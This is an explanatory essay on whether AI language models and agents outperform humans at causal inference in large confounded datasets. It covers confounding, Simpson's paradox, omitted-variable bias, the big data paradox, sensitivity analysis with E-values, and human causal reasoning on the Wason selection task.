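# Whether AI reasoners outperform humans at causal inference in large confounded datasets

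## The question and the basic ideas of causal inference

Causal inference is the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another, and how large the effect is. Its best-known tool is the randomised trial, a study in which chance decides who gets the treatment, which can be anything tested as a cause, such as a drug, a policy or a training course. Most data, including hospital records, tax files and the logs of an online shop, are observational, meaning that they were recorded without anyone assigning the treatment by chance. In such data, two things can rise and fall together because a third affects both. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the stock example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together because hot weather increases both.

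Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both, and that third factor is easy to spot. In a table with a million patients and four hundred columns, the third factor is much harder to spot and may not be in the table at all. AI reasoners now attempt causal inference too, and the question is whether they do it better than people. The term "AI reasoners" covers language models, which are AI systems trained on text and here answer causal questions from a description, and AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code on the data.

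### The claim in three steps

The argument for expecting machines to outperform humans is that human causal intuition is suited to social life, meaning small groups, visible actions and other people's motives, while large confounded datasets require something else. On this view, machines will handle these datasets better, and people will misjudge the machines' findings because those findings will conflict with an intuition that doesn't suit the data.

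*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that human causal thinking suits the conditions people live in. Most everyday events have one cause worth naming (the vase broke because the cat knocked it off the shelf). Attention and working memory hold only a few things at a time, so people tend to think about two objects and one interaction. They infer intentions from actions and assign credit and blame. When they are unsure, they experiment. If a light comes on whenever a switch moves, a hidden cause might be behind both, but a person who flips the switch at a time of their own choosing can mostly rule this out. This last habit seems the most important here, because observational data, such as old hospital records, don't allow the experiments that human causal learning relies on.

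Lange and Kording, however, conclude that machine learning should borrow from human causal cognition, because people can apply causal knowledge to situations they have never met, such as a balloon landing on a porcupine, and machine learning systems have been weak at this. They also hold that scale alone does not remove confounding, and that doing so takes either knowledge of the subject or a different kind of data. People have such knowledge, so the niche argument makes it plausible that they struggle with large tables, but showing it requires experiments on human causal judgement.

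Large datasets can reveal very small differences. Finke (2026), in *In Praise of Observational Evidence*, recalls that Pierre-Simon Laplace, in an analysis published in 1781, found the proportion of boys among newborns to be 0.38% higher in London than in Paris. Laplace had data on more than 1.93 million births, and few randomised trials even now could detect so small a difference. But the records did not show why the cities differed. To find the reason, an analyst has to decide which other facts about London and Paris to hold fixed, and the more facts are recorded, the more of these decisions the analyst can get wrong.

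The claim that machines will therefore do better often rests on an extrapolation. Kording Lab's slides *Machine learning for causality?* open with Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that general-purpose machine learning eventually beats clever human solutions, as it did in chess, Go, and speech and image recognition. But a chess program can learn from the result of every game, whereas an estimated treatment effect can be checked only by running a trial, so a learning system has far less to learn from. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch defends a bolder view, which Galli (2023) describes in a reply, *Causal Inference from Big Data?*. Pietsch argues that machine learning on big data gives reliable predictions and effective interventions, and that this supports the assumption that the algorithms correctly identify causes. Effective interventions would be good evidence for that assumption, but reliable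 predictions would not, because one thing can predict another without causing it, as ice cream sales predict drownings.

The clause about people misjudging machine findings could be true even if machines were no better than people at causal inference. It covers both rejecting a true result because it looks odd and accepting a false one because a computer produced it.

### What a treatment effect is

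For each unit *i*, say a patient, write Y_i(1) for the outcome with the treatment and Y_i(0) for the outcome without it. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits the notation to Jerzy Neyman, who used it in 1923. The treatment effect for the patient is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), and its mean over the population is the average treatment effect:

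E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Researchers can observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes. Comparing a patient's headache before and after an aspirin does not solve this problem, because the headache might have gone away anyway. Ding treats the person before the aspirin and the same person afterwards as two separate units, each with one outcome missing.

The notation also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes, which is false for flu vaccines. The second is that "the treatment" is one definite thing, which is doubtful for "losing weight", since diet, exercise and surgery may have different effects on health.

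What an analyst can compute directly is the difference in average outcome between people who had the treatment and people who did not. A line of algebra splits that difference in two:

E[Y | treated] − E[Y | untreated] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated] + ( E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated] )

The first term on the right is the average causal effect of the treatment on those who received it. The term in brackets is the difference in average outcomes that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had been treated.

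Ding shows how large that gap can be by simulating 500 patients. The treatment harms them by half a unit on average, but it helps those who would have done well without it. A perfect doctor, who knows the treatment's effect on each patient, treats only those it will not harm. The treated patients then do 2.17 units better than the others, so a naive reader would recommend the treatment to everyone. A clueless doctor, who flips a coin for each patient, gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect of −0.5. With infinitely many such patients, the perfect doctor's difference would be about 2.29. Of this, 0.64 is the treatment's benefit to the people treated, and 1.65 is how much better they would have done than the others without any treatment.

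The doctor's good judgement biases the comparison because it makes treatment depend on what the doctor knows about the patient. A coin flip is independent of both potential outcomes, so E[Y(0)] is the same in both groups and the bracket is zero. On average over the coin flips, the groups are also balanced on every characteristic of the patients, including those that nobody measured or thought of. Any single trial may still put the healthier patients on one side by chance, but the experimenter knows the coin's probabilities and can calculate how large such imbalances are likely to be. In 1935, R. A. Fisher gave both the balance and the calculable error as reasons for randomising.

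### Confounders, mediators and colliders

When treatment isn't assigned at random, researchers usually try to compare like with like by holding other variables fixed. Whether holding a variable fixed helps depends on where it sits in the chain of causes.

In the ice cream example, hot weather is a confounder because it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Comparing only days of equal temperature removes the misleading link.

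A mediator lies on the path from the treatment to the outcome. A reader who replied to Finke's Asterisk essay on the magazine's Substack gave the example of lung cancer, which smoking causes and which can lead to death. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same cancer status excludes one of the main ways smoking kills, which makes smoking look safer than it is.

A collider is something that two other variables both influence, and holding it fixed creates a link that was not there. The same reader's example is professional basketball. Height and skill both help a player reach the NBA. Among people who have got there, the short ones must be exceptionally skilled, so height and skill look opposed, even if they have nothing to do with each other in the population at large. (The reader had first called lung cancer a collider, then posted a correction. The categories are easy to mix up even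 for people who know them.)

Adding more variables to an analysis therefore does not guarantee a better answer. The reader complained that large datasets make it easier to control for many variables but harder to work out which ones to control for.

### Simpson's paradox and the kidney stones

Confounding can be strong enough to reverse a comparison. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Charig, 1995) quotes Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, who treat the paradox as an extreme example of confounding. The standard illustration comes from a study that Charig and colleagues published in 1986 on patients who had kidney stones removed in London hospitals between 1972 and 1985.

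Treatment A was open surgery. Treatment B was a keyhole operation, in which the surgeon takes the stone out through a small incision.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B has the higher success rate overall, but A has the higher rate for both small and large stones. Bonovas and Piovani (2023) explain in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* that such a reversal involves an overlooked confounder that is unevenly distributed between the groups. Here the confounder is stone size. Large stones are harder to treat with either operation, and three quarters of A's patients had them, against fewer than a quarter of B's. Bottou explains in *Confounding* that doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications except for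 patients with very large stones. A's 78% is therefore an average over mostly hard cases, while B's 83% is an average over mostly easy ones.

The repair is to give both treatments the same mix of patients. Write T for the treatment and X for stone size. Then the average outcome if everyone received treatment *t* is

E[Y(t)] = Σ_x E[Y | T = t, X = x] · P(X = x)

The adjustment formula weights the success rate within each stone size by the proportion of all 700 patients who had stones of that size. Of the 700, 357 (51%) had small stones.

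- Treatment A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83%
- Treatment B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% ≈ 78%

The order flips, and A leads by about five percentage points. *Causal Confirmation Measures* weights the same data in the same way and also puts A ahead. Ding points out that true treatment effects, unlike the raw comparison, can never show the paradox. The overall effect is the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by subgroup size, so if A is better for both small and large stones, it must be better overall.

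### Identification and estimation

The finer table is not always the right one to use. Suppose the numbers stayed the same, but the rows were labeled "little swelling the next day" and "much swelling the next day" instead of "small stones" and "large stones", and chance had decided who got which operation. Swelling would then be a mediator, partly a result of the operation, so an analyst who wanted the total effect should not adjust for it. The pooled figures would be right, and B would be the better treatment. Because the numbers are identical in both situations, no calculation on them can distinguish the two. The analyst has to know that a stone's size is set before the operation and that the swelling comes after it.

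This is why the field separates identification from estimation. Identification means showing that the data can answer the causal question under stated assumptions. For the kidney stones, the main assumption is that, among patients with stones of the same size, the choice of operation was unrelated to how well a patient would have fared under either. Each operation must also occur at each stone size, or there is nothing to compare. Ding calls the main assumption fundamentally untestable because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. Bottou suggests it could fail because an experienced surgeon may have been available for only some patients, which could have affected both the choice of operation and its success. The table can't show whether accounting for the surgeon would reverse the ranking a second time.

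Estimation is computing the size of the effect once identification is settled. This takes a minute when patients are divided only by two stone sizes. But twenty yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million possible combinations, most of which contain no patients or only patients who had the same treatment, so the analyst needs a statistical model to fill in the missing comparisons.

Two kinds of error follow from the split. Statistical error shrinks as the sample grows, while bias, which comes from a failure of identification, remains however large the sample is. Statistical error is still large in the kidney data. The usual 95% interval around A's five-point lead runs from about one point in B's favour to twelve in A's, so the example illustrates the arithmetic better than it shows which treatment works better.

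### What counts as a machine, and as doing better

Writers on this subject use "machine analysis" for at least three different things. One is a statistical learning method run by a person. In the simplest version, described in Ding's textbook, the person fits one predictive model to the treated units and another to the untreated, uses both to predict every unit's two potential outcomes, and averages the differences. The models can be complex, like the decision-tree methods that Jennifer Hill championed for this purpose in 2011. But a person still chooses the treatment, the outcome and the variables to hold fixed, so identification remains human work. If such a method beats simple regression, the result compares two tools used by people and is no evidence about AI reasoners.

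*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compares language models' judgements with human ones on a small text problem in which two independent causes share an effect, with no dataset to analyse. Du and colleagues did supply data. They simulated the health effects of a drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time. Each model was right in two cases out of four, the rate expected by chance. All three models are now old, and the test provides little evidence about current ones, but the weakness comes from answering directly, which lets a model rely on what words usually mean without computing anything.

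AI agents can run code to analyze data. Nottingham's *Let's automate causal inference* describes one called Causal AI Scientist. The user supplies a dataset with some notes on it and asks a question in plain language. The agent picks a method of causal inference, runs a script to apply it, and returns an estimate with its statistical significance and some comments on the method's assumptions. The agent thus handles identification as well as estimation. When Du and colleagues let ten models write analysis code before answering, scores rose on every type of task, so a result for models answering from text is a poor guide to what agents can do.

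"Outperform" is just as vague. Most obviously, it means producing an estimate closer to the truth, which we can check only when we know the truth from a simulation or a randomised trial. It can also mean making fewer errors of method, such as holding a mediator fixed. Du and colleagues scored their models this way, with a marking scheme for each pitfall. An analyst can make such an error and still get an accurate estimate by luck, or avoid them all and get an inaccurate one because nobody recorded a confounder.

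A third possible meaning is less scatter between analysts. In a many-analysts study, many teams separately answer the same question from the same data, and the spread of their answers indicates how much the result depends on who did the work. Low scatter is welcome but proves little by itself, since ten analysts who all pool the kidney-stone patients will get the same number and all favour the wrong treatment. The last meaning is honest reporting of uncertainty. A 95% interval should contain the truth about 95 times in 100, and an analyst who reports A's lead with its wide interval has done better than one who reports only "five points". A machine might well show less scatter than human analysts but report its uncertainty less accurately.

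The answer also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* takes its human answers from a psychology experiment by Rehder and Waldmann (2017), and beating participants in such an experiment doesn't show that an AI would beat an epidemiologist. Trained analysts know about confounders and colliders, and they use software for the arithmetic while choosing the design themselves. They still make mistakes. City Journal reports that a charity that had relied on a 2021 study of technology clusters hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend it, and Wiebe found technical and coding errors that undermined the study's conclusions. For a hospital deciding whether to give its records to an AI agent, the relevant comparison is with someone like the researcher behind that study, who is trained and has the same software as the agent but can still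 make mistakes.

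## Why more data does not remove confounding

Suppose a hospital gives its analyst, human or machine, the records of a million patients per treatment group instead of a thousand. The estimate of the treatment effect becomes far more precise, but a hidden confounder that biased the smaller comparison biases the larger one by the same amount. The added precision makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

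### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error is the part of an estimate's error that depends on which patients happened to end up in the data. When an analyst compares the average outcomes of two groups of *n* people each, the typical size of this error, known as the standard error, is

σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies from person to person. A hundred times as many people cut the standard error to a tenth. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

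To see how bias behaves, suppose that some people have a hidden factor U, which adds γ points to their outcome whether or not they get the treatment T. The treatment itself adds τ points:

Y = α + τT + γU + noise

Write p₁ for the share of treated people who have the factor and p₀ for the share of untreated people who have it. The difference between the two groups' averages is then

E[Y | treated] − E[Y | untreated] = τ + γ × (p₁ − p₀)

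The last term is the omitted-variable bias. It equals the confounder's effect on the outcome times the confounder's imbalance between the groups, so it does not depend on the sample size. If the analyst already adjusts for other variables, the relevant imbalance is the one that remains after the adjustment. A hidden confounder therefore causes less bias when one of those variables tracks it closely.

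Suppose a treatment has no effect (τ = 0) on an outcome with a standard deviation of 10. A hidden factor adds 2 points to the outcome and is 10 percentage points more common among the treated. The bias is 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 points.

| People per group | 95% interval around the estimate | Chance that the interval contains the true effect, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.88 | 93% |
| 10,000 | ±0.28 | 71% |
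| 100,000 | ±0.09 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.03 | practically 0 |

With a thousand people per group, the bias is small compared with the random error, and the analyst will usually report, correctly, that the data show no clear effect. With a million per group, the estimate will be close to 0.2 and about 14 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10⁴⁴ comparisons, so the analyst can rule out chance, but the hidden factor could still explain the gap.

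The million-patient comparison still has some value. Its error of 0.2 is about what a randomised trial with 5,000 people per group would typically have, and less than half the typical error of a trial with 1,000 per group. This supports Finke's point that observational evidence is an efficient way to learn, since the records often already exist. But the interval from the 5,000-per-group trial would be ±0.39, which fairly reflects its error, while the interval from the observational study would be ±0.03, much narrower than its error warrants. An analyst who sees only the observational data can't tell whether the bias is 0.2 or 2.

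*Bit by Bit*, in its section *Big*, lists other uses for large datasets, including measuring differences between subgroups and studying rare events. Recording more variables can also help where adding more rows does not, because analysts can adjust for a confounder that is in the data. Detailed tax records reduce confounding in practice for this reason.

Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, used a simulation to test how well statistical significance separates real effects from false ones. Their regression had ten predictors. Two had meaningful effects on the outcome, two had trivial effects, two had no effect but shared a hidden cause with the outcome, and four were unrelated to it. With 1,000 observations, only the strongest true effects were consistently highly significant. With 1,000,000 observations, the trivial and confounded predictors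 looked nearly as convincing as the meaningful ones.

### One correlation, three causal graphs

A causal graph is a drawing in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Suppose a survey finds that people who exercise more (X) are in a better mood (Y), with a correlation of 0.5. Exercise may improve mood, a good mood may lead people to exercise more, or good health (U), which the survey did not record, may increase both. In the table below, every variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

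| Causal graph | How the values arise | Average change in Y if an experimenter raises X by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Y = 0.5X + noise | 0.5 |
| X ← Y | X = 0.5Y + noise | 0 |
| X ← U → Y | X = 0.71U + noise; Y = 0.71U + separate noise | 0 |

If all the variables follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the three graphs produce exactly the same distribution of X and Y. Statisticians call such graphs observationally equivalent. Any method that uses only X and Y must therefore return the same answer in all three cases. An answer of 0.5 is wrong if mood drives exercise or health drives both, while 0 is wrong if exercise drives mood.

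To tell these explanations apart, a human or machine needs an assumption from outside the data, which neither harder thinking nor more rows can replace. Knowing that the exercise came before the mood was measured rules out X ← Y. Knowing that a coin flip decided who exercised rules out both X ← Y and the common cause. Some statistical methods can tell X → Y from X ← Y when the noise is not bell-shaped, but the analyst has to assume something about the form of the relationship and, usually, that there is no hidden common cause.

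Recording more variables helps a little. If two variables are unrelated in general but related among people with the same value of a third, the third is probably a collider, so the arrows from the other two point to it. Causal discovery algorithms search for such patterns. They often find a set of graphs that fit the data equally well but agree on the direction of only some arrows. Yoo and Ioannidis write that researchers have rarely applied these algorithms successfully, and that large datasets may show little or nothing about causal structure unless researchers specify one in advance.

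So if a machine outperforms a person on data like these, it must have started from better assumptions or worked out their consequences more accurately. A language model could get its assumptions from the text it was trained on, just as a doctor could get them from years of seeing patients.

### The big data paradox

Large datasets can also mislead because of who is in them. This problem is separate from confounding, which concerns who gets the treatment, but the two are easy to confuse because collecting more data fixes neither.

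Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, studied the simplest possible task, estimating a population's average from the people who happen to be in a dataset. If the dataset covers a share *f* of the population, the error is exactly

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is again the standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. Random sampling keeps ρ tiny, around 1/√N for a population of N people. When people select themselves, no mechanism keeps ρ close to zero, and even a very small ρ makes the estimate much less accurate when the population is large.

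Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls taken before it together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose the race is tied, and 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer the polls, against 1.05% of everyone else. That makes ρ about −0.005, which is close to what Meng estimated from a large election survey. The pooled polls would then put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. The number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate answer is

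f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (0.01/0.99) × 40,000 ≈ 400

An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points, when a realistic margin would be about 5. Meng called this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, the paradox arises because the error bars count only sampling error.

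This could be checked during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. The Delphi-Facebook survey, which recruited Facebook users, had about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, and for part of April it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 respondents per wave, was off by 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

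The CDC's count also had errors, but Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of 5% and 10%, which are too small to explain gaps of this size. The gaps arose partly because graduates were more likely both to respond and to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey did not correct for education. The Household Pulse corrected for education and race and still missed by 14 points. Adjusting for the recorded differences between respondents and everyone else left the unrecorded differences in place, much as adjusting for recorded confounders leaves the bias from unrecorded ones.

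*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* finds the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average and one with 2,700 overestimated it by 14. The smaller survey's error was still large, so being small doesn't make a survey accurate. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate. The Axios-Ipsos panel probably did well because Ipsos recruited its members by postal address and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none at home.

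The difference from confounding is clearest in a register that covers everyone in a country. There, *f* = 1, Meng's formula gives an error of zero, and the register's averages are exact. But if doctors give a drug mainly to their sicker patients, a comparison of people who took it with people who did not is still confounded. Conversely, a randomised trial of volunteers has no confounding, but its result may not hold for people who would never volunteer.

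### Many hospitals and many columns

Large datasets often come from merging smaller ones, which creates problems that a single hospital's records would not have. Yoo and Ioannidis simulated ten sites of 500 people each, with a true treatment effect of 0.40 at every site. A hidden confounder worked differently at each site, as might happen if hospitals receive different kinds of referrals. Some sites overestimated the effect, others underestimated it, and several found an effect in the opposite direction. An analyst could easily have concluded that the treatment helps in some places and harms in others. When they pooled the sites and made them differ more in the hidden confounder, the pooled estimate moved away from 0.40 but looked just as precise. They argue that pooling data without accounting for its source can do worse than the older practice of running small studies and combining their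 results.

Merging also requires common definitions. One study may record asthma from a parents' questionnaire and another from a doctor's diagnosis, but the merged table has a single "asthma" column. In a simulation with 800 people, a noisy merged measure of the exposure shrank a true slope of 0.70 to nearly 0.10. Random measurement error like this usually hides real effects instead of creating false ones, but more data does not fix it and only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

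With hundreds of recorded variables, the analyst also must choose which to adjust for. In another of Yoo and Ioannidis's simulations, the true effect was 2.05 and the unadjusted estimate was 2.8. Adjusting for the main confounder lowered the estimate to about 2.4, and adding four more variables hardly changed it but widened the interval. Many analysts leave the choice to software that keeps the variables that predict the outcome well. Such software can drop a confounder that is only weakly linked to the outcome but strongly linked to the treatment. It can also keep a collider, such as how often a person visits a clinic, which may depend on both the treatment and the person's unrecorded health.

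All of these are simulations that Yoo and Ioannidis designed to contain the problem. They show that such problems can occur and that a larger dataset does not fix them, but not how often real studies are affected. Their most practical advice may be that researchers should sometimes admit that a large dataset cannot answer the question. That advice goes against the current trend. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found that papers that used one US health survey to link a single factor to a single illness rose from about four a year to 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

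### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

An analyst can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. This idea grew out of the dispute over smoking. An early study by Hammond and Horn found lung cancer 10.73 times as common among cigarette smokers as among non-smokers. R. A. Fisher, who had championed randomisation, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and get cancer. A critic objected that genes could not explain why lung cancer had become more common over the years. Fisher replied in the pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959) that they did not have to, because the rise and the gap between smokers and non-smokers could have different causes.

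Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues gave a better answer in 1959 in *Smoking and lung cancer*, which the *International Journal of Epidemiology* reprinted in 2009. Suppose smoking does nothing, and a gene multiplies everyone's risk of cancer by *m*. If a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, the ratio of the two groups' cancer rates is

(1 + (m − 1)p₁) / (1 + (m − 1)p₀)

This never exceeds p₁/p₀, however large *m* is. The gene would therefore have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If one non-smoker in ten carried it, more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible.

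Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, made the argument stricter and extended it to any number of hidden confounders of any kind. Let *a* be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is commoner among the treated than the untreated, and *b* the largest ratio by which the confounder can change the risk of the outcome. Confounding can then inflate the relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) by a factor of at most

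ab / (a + b − 1)

For a gene with *a* and *b* both equal to 10.73, the factor is only 5.63. Smoking would still nearly double the risk of lung cancer, since 10.73/5.63 = 1.91. To find how strong the gene would really have to be, set *a* and *b* equal and solve for the value at which the factor matches the observed relative risk, RR. The solution is the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An association with a relative risk of 2 has an E-value of 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41, which means that a confounder 3.41 times as common among the treated that also multiplies the risk by 3.41 could be just strong enough to explain the whole association. A confounder that is weaker in one respect has to be stronger in the other, so one that is only 2.5 times as common among the treated has to multiply the risk by 6. The E-value for smoking and lung cancer is 20.95.

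The small effects that only large datasets can detect have low E-values. For a relative risk of 1.05, the E-value is about 1.28, so a hidden factor that is 28% more common among the treated and raises the risk by 28% would be enough to explain the effect. Age, income or a health-conscious lifestyle could easily do that if nobody had recorded it properly. More data raises the E-value for the lower end of the 95% interval towards 1.28, but not beyond it.

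Similar arguments are still used. *The impossible confounder* applies a simpler test to the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines by checking whether *a* times *b* is at least as large as the observed relative risk. A confounder that fails this test is too weak to explain the observed relative risk, but a confounder can also pass and still be too weak. If *a* and *b* are both 2, for example, their product is 4, but under Ding and VanderWeele's formula the confounder can inflate the relative risk by a factor of at most 1.33.

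An E-value does not show whether a confounder of that strength exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) criticises it for this and proposes using probabilities instead of a threshold. That would make the conclusion more useful, but someone still has to decide how probable strong confounders are, and the data under analysis cannot determine this. The E-value also covers only confounding, so a study can have a high E-value and still be wrong because of bad measurements. *A First Course in Causal Inference* adds that this kind of analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes. For an outcome measured in points, as in the worked example above, the omitted-variable formula can do a similar job. A factor that adds 4 points and is 5 percentage points more common among the treated would explain an estimate of 0.2, and so would one that adds 1 point and is 20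 percentage points more common.

### Negative controls and calibration

Another way to look for hidden bias is to run the analysis on a question whose answer is already known. A negative control is an outcome that the suspected confounder can affect but the treatment cannot. Suppose people who had a flu vaccine are less likely to die in winter, and an analyst suspects that healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated. The analyst can check whether the vaccinated were also less likely to die in the summer before they had the vaccine. If they were, the two groups differed from the start, and at least part of the winter gap may not be due to the vaccine.

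A single negative control can miss confounding or raise a false alarm. Yoo and Ioannidis recommend testing a dataset and a method more broadly against associations that earlier research has firmly established, including pairs known to have no effect. If the analysis finds significant results for pairs with no effect, the analyst can check how strict the significance threshold would have to be to exclude them, and whether real effects would still pass it.

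The analyst can also use the pairs to measure how large the errors are. In the worked example with a million people per group, the estimate was 0.2 and the standard error 0.014, so the estimate was 14 standard errors from zero. Suppose the analyst runs the same method on fifty treatments known to do nothing, and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. That spread includes the bias, and an estimate of 0.2 is only one standard deviation from zero, which is an ordinary result for a treatment that does not work.

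Software can easily run fifty such analyses, but choosing the pairs is harder. Someone has to know that the true effect in each pair is zero, and the biases in the pairs must resemble the bias in the comparison of interest. If doctors save the new drug for their sickest patients but prescribe the fifty old drugs to all kinds of patients, testing the method on the old drugs will make it look more reliable than it is for the new one.

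## How people judge causes, and where social reasoning misleads them

A dataset alone can't show which of its associations are causal, so anyone who analyses it has to make assumptions. People make assumptions about causes all the time, mostly without noticing. The argument that they make bad ones about large datasets starts with a claim about what human intelligence evolved for.

### Intelligence for social life

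In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) tried to explain why apes in laboratories solve problems that seem far harder than anything they face in the wild. Humphrey, a psychologist, had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, and they did little except eat, sleep and play. Food was plentiful, and an ape can learn where to find it by trial and error or by copying others. Humphrey argued that the difficult part of an ape's life is dealing with other apes. They react, so a trick that worked on a rival yesterday may fail today, and an ape that wants something from another has to think several moves ahead, like a chess player. If clever apes get their way more often and have more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, and intelligence keeps rising.

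A mind suited to social life may do worse on problems that are not social. Humphrey predicted that people would treat inanimate things as if they could negotiate with them. A gambler who keeps betting on red because it has lost so often acts as if the roulette wheel will eventually give in.

Humphrey's theory had little evidence behind it. He wrote in a postscript that it requires that more intelligent species live in more complex societies, but that nobody had agreed on how to measure intelligence or social complexity. Wolves and orang-utans seemed to be exceptions. The theory doesn't imply that people are bound to fail with data. Humphrey thought that the same social intelligence had produced science, after thinkers had trained themselves to stop bargaining with nature.

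The best-known evidence that people see minds in things that have none comes from Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 paper *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They showed 34 viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle, then asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from each other. The result shows how readily people see intentions, but the viewers had no data to judge. Heider and Simmel had also planned every movement, so seeing a plan in them was not clearly a mistake.

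### The card task

A more direct test of the social theory uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

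The answer is the A and the 8. The A might have a number other than 7 on its back, and the 8 might have an A. Turning over the 7 is pointless, because the rule doesn't say that only an A can go with a 7. Most people choose the A and the 7, or the A alone, and only about one in ten gets it right.

The social version has the same logical form. A police officer has to check that anyone drinking beer is over 19. The four cards stand for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 16-year-old and a 22-year-old, and most people see at once that the officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments and counted how often people gave each of the four most common answers. The correct pair made up 19% of these answers for abstract rules, 29% for everyday factual rules and 64% for rules about what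 people may or must do.

The beer rule might be easy just because it is familiar. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested this with rules from invented cultures, such as a rule that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a rationed treat that a man had to earn by getting the tattoo. In another, men with tattoos lived in a different place from other men, and perhaps ate whatever grew there. Each experiment used 24 Harvard students. In the first, 75% chose the correct cards when the rule was a bargain, against 21% when it was only a description. In the second, 71% and 25% did. Students did worse on a familiar factual rule about transport than on the unfamiliar bargains, with 46% choosing correctly in the first experiment and 38% in the second.

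Cosmides proposed that natural selection had given people a special ability to detect cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Two further experiments tested whether people were looking for cheaters or just reasoning more logically. Cosmides reversed the rule, so that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava. Logically, the cards to check are now the man with a tattoo and the man who doesn't eat cassava. But neither of them can have cheated, and only one of 48 students chose that pair. Instead, 67% in one experiment and 75% in the other chose the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava, as people looking for cheaters would.

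The main reply, *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995), argues that most people interpret the rule as they would any remark, rather than reasoning about the cards. They look for whatever makes the rule worth saying, then pick the cards that test this. "If there is an A, there is a 7" sounds like a claim that some cards have both, so people check the A and the 7. "If you drink beer, you must be over 19" sounds like a ban on underage drinking, so they look for underage drinkers. On this account, a rule on any subject should become easy to test if the context makes the exception easy to imagine and important to know about.

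Sperber and colleagues tested this in four experiments that involved factual claims and no bargains. Each compared a version designed to draw attention to the exception with one that was not.

| Claim to check | Why an exception would matter | Correct | Correct in the comparison version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in a sect who have children have had sex | The leader is suspected of creating "virgin mothers" by artificial insemination | 78% | 26% |
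| Male volunteers for childcare are married | The speaker thinks that bachelors have no interest in children | 65% | 16% |
| People of working age have jobs | A prince is denying that his country has unemployment | 70% | 25% |
| Cards with a 6 have an E on the back | The machine that prints them used to get this wrong | 57% | 5% |

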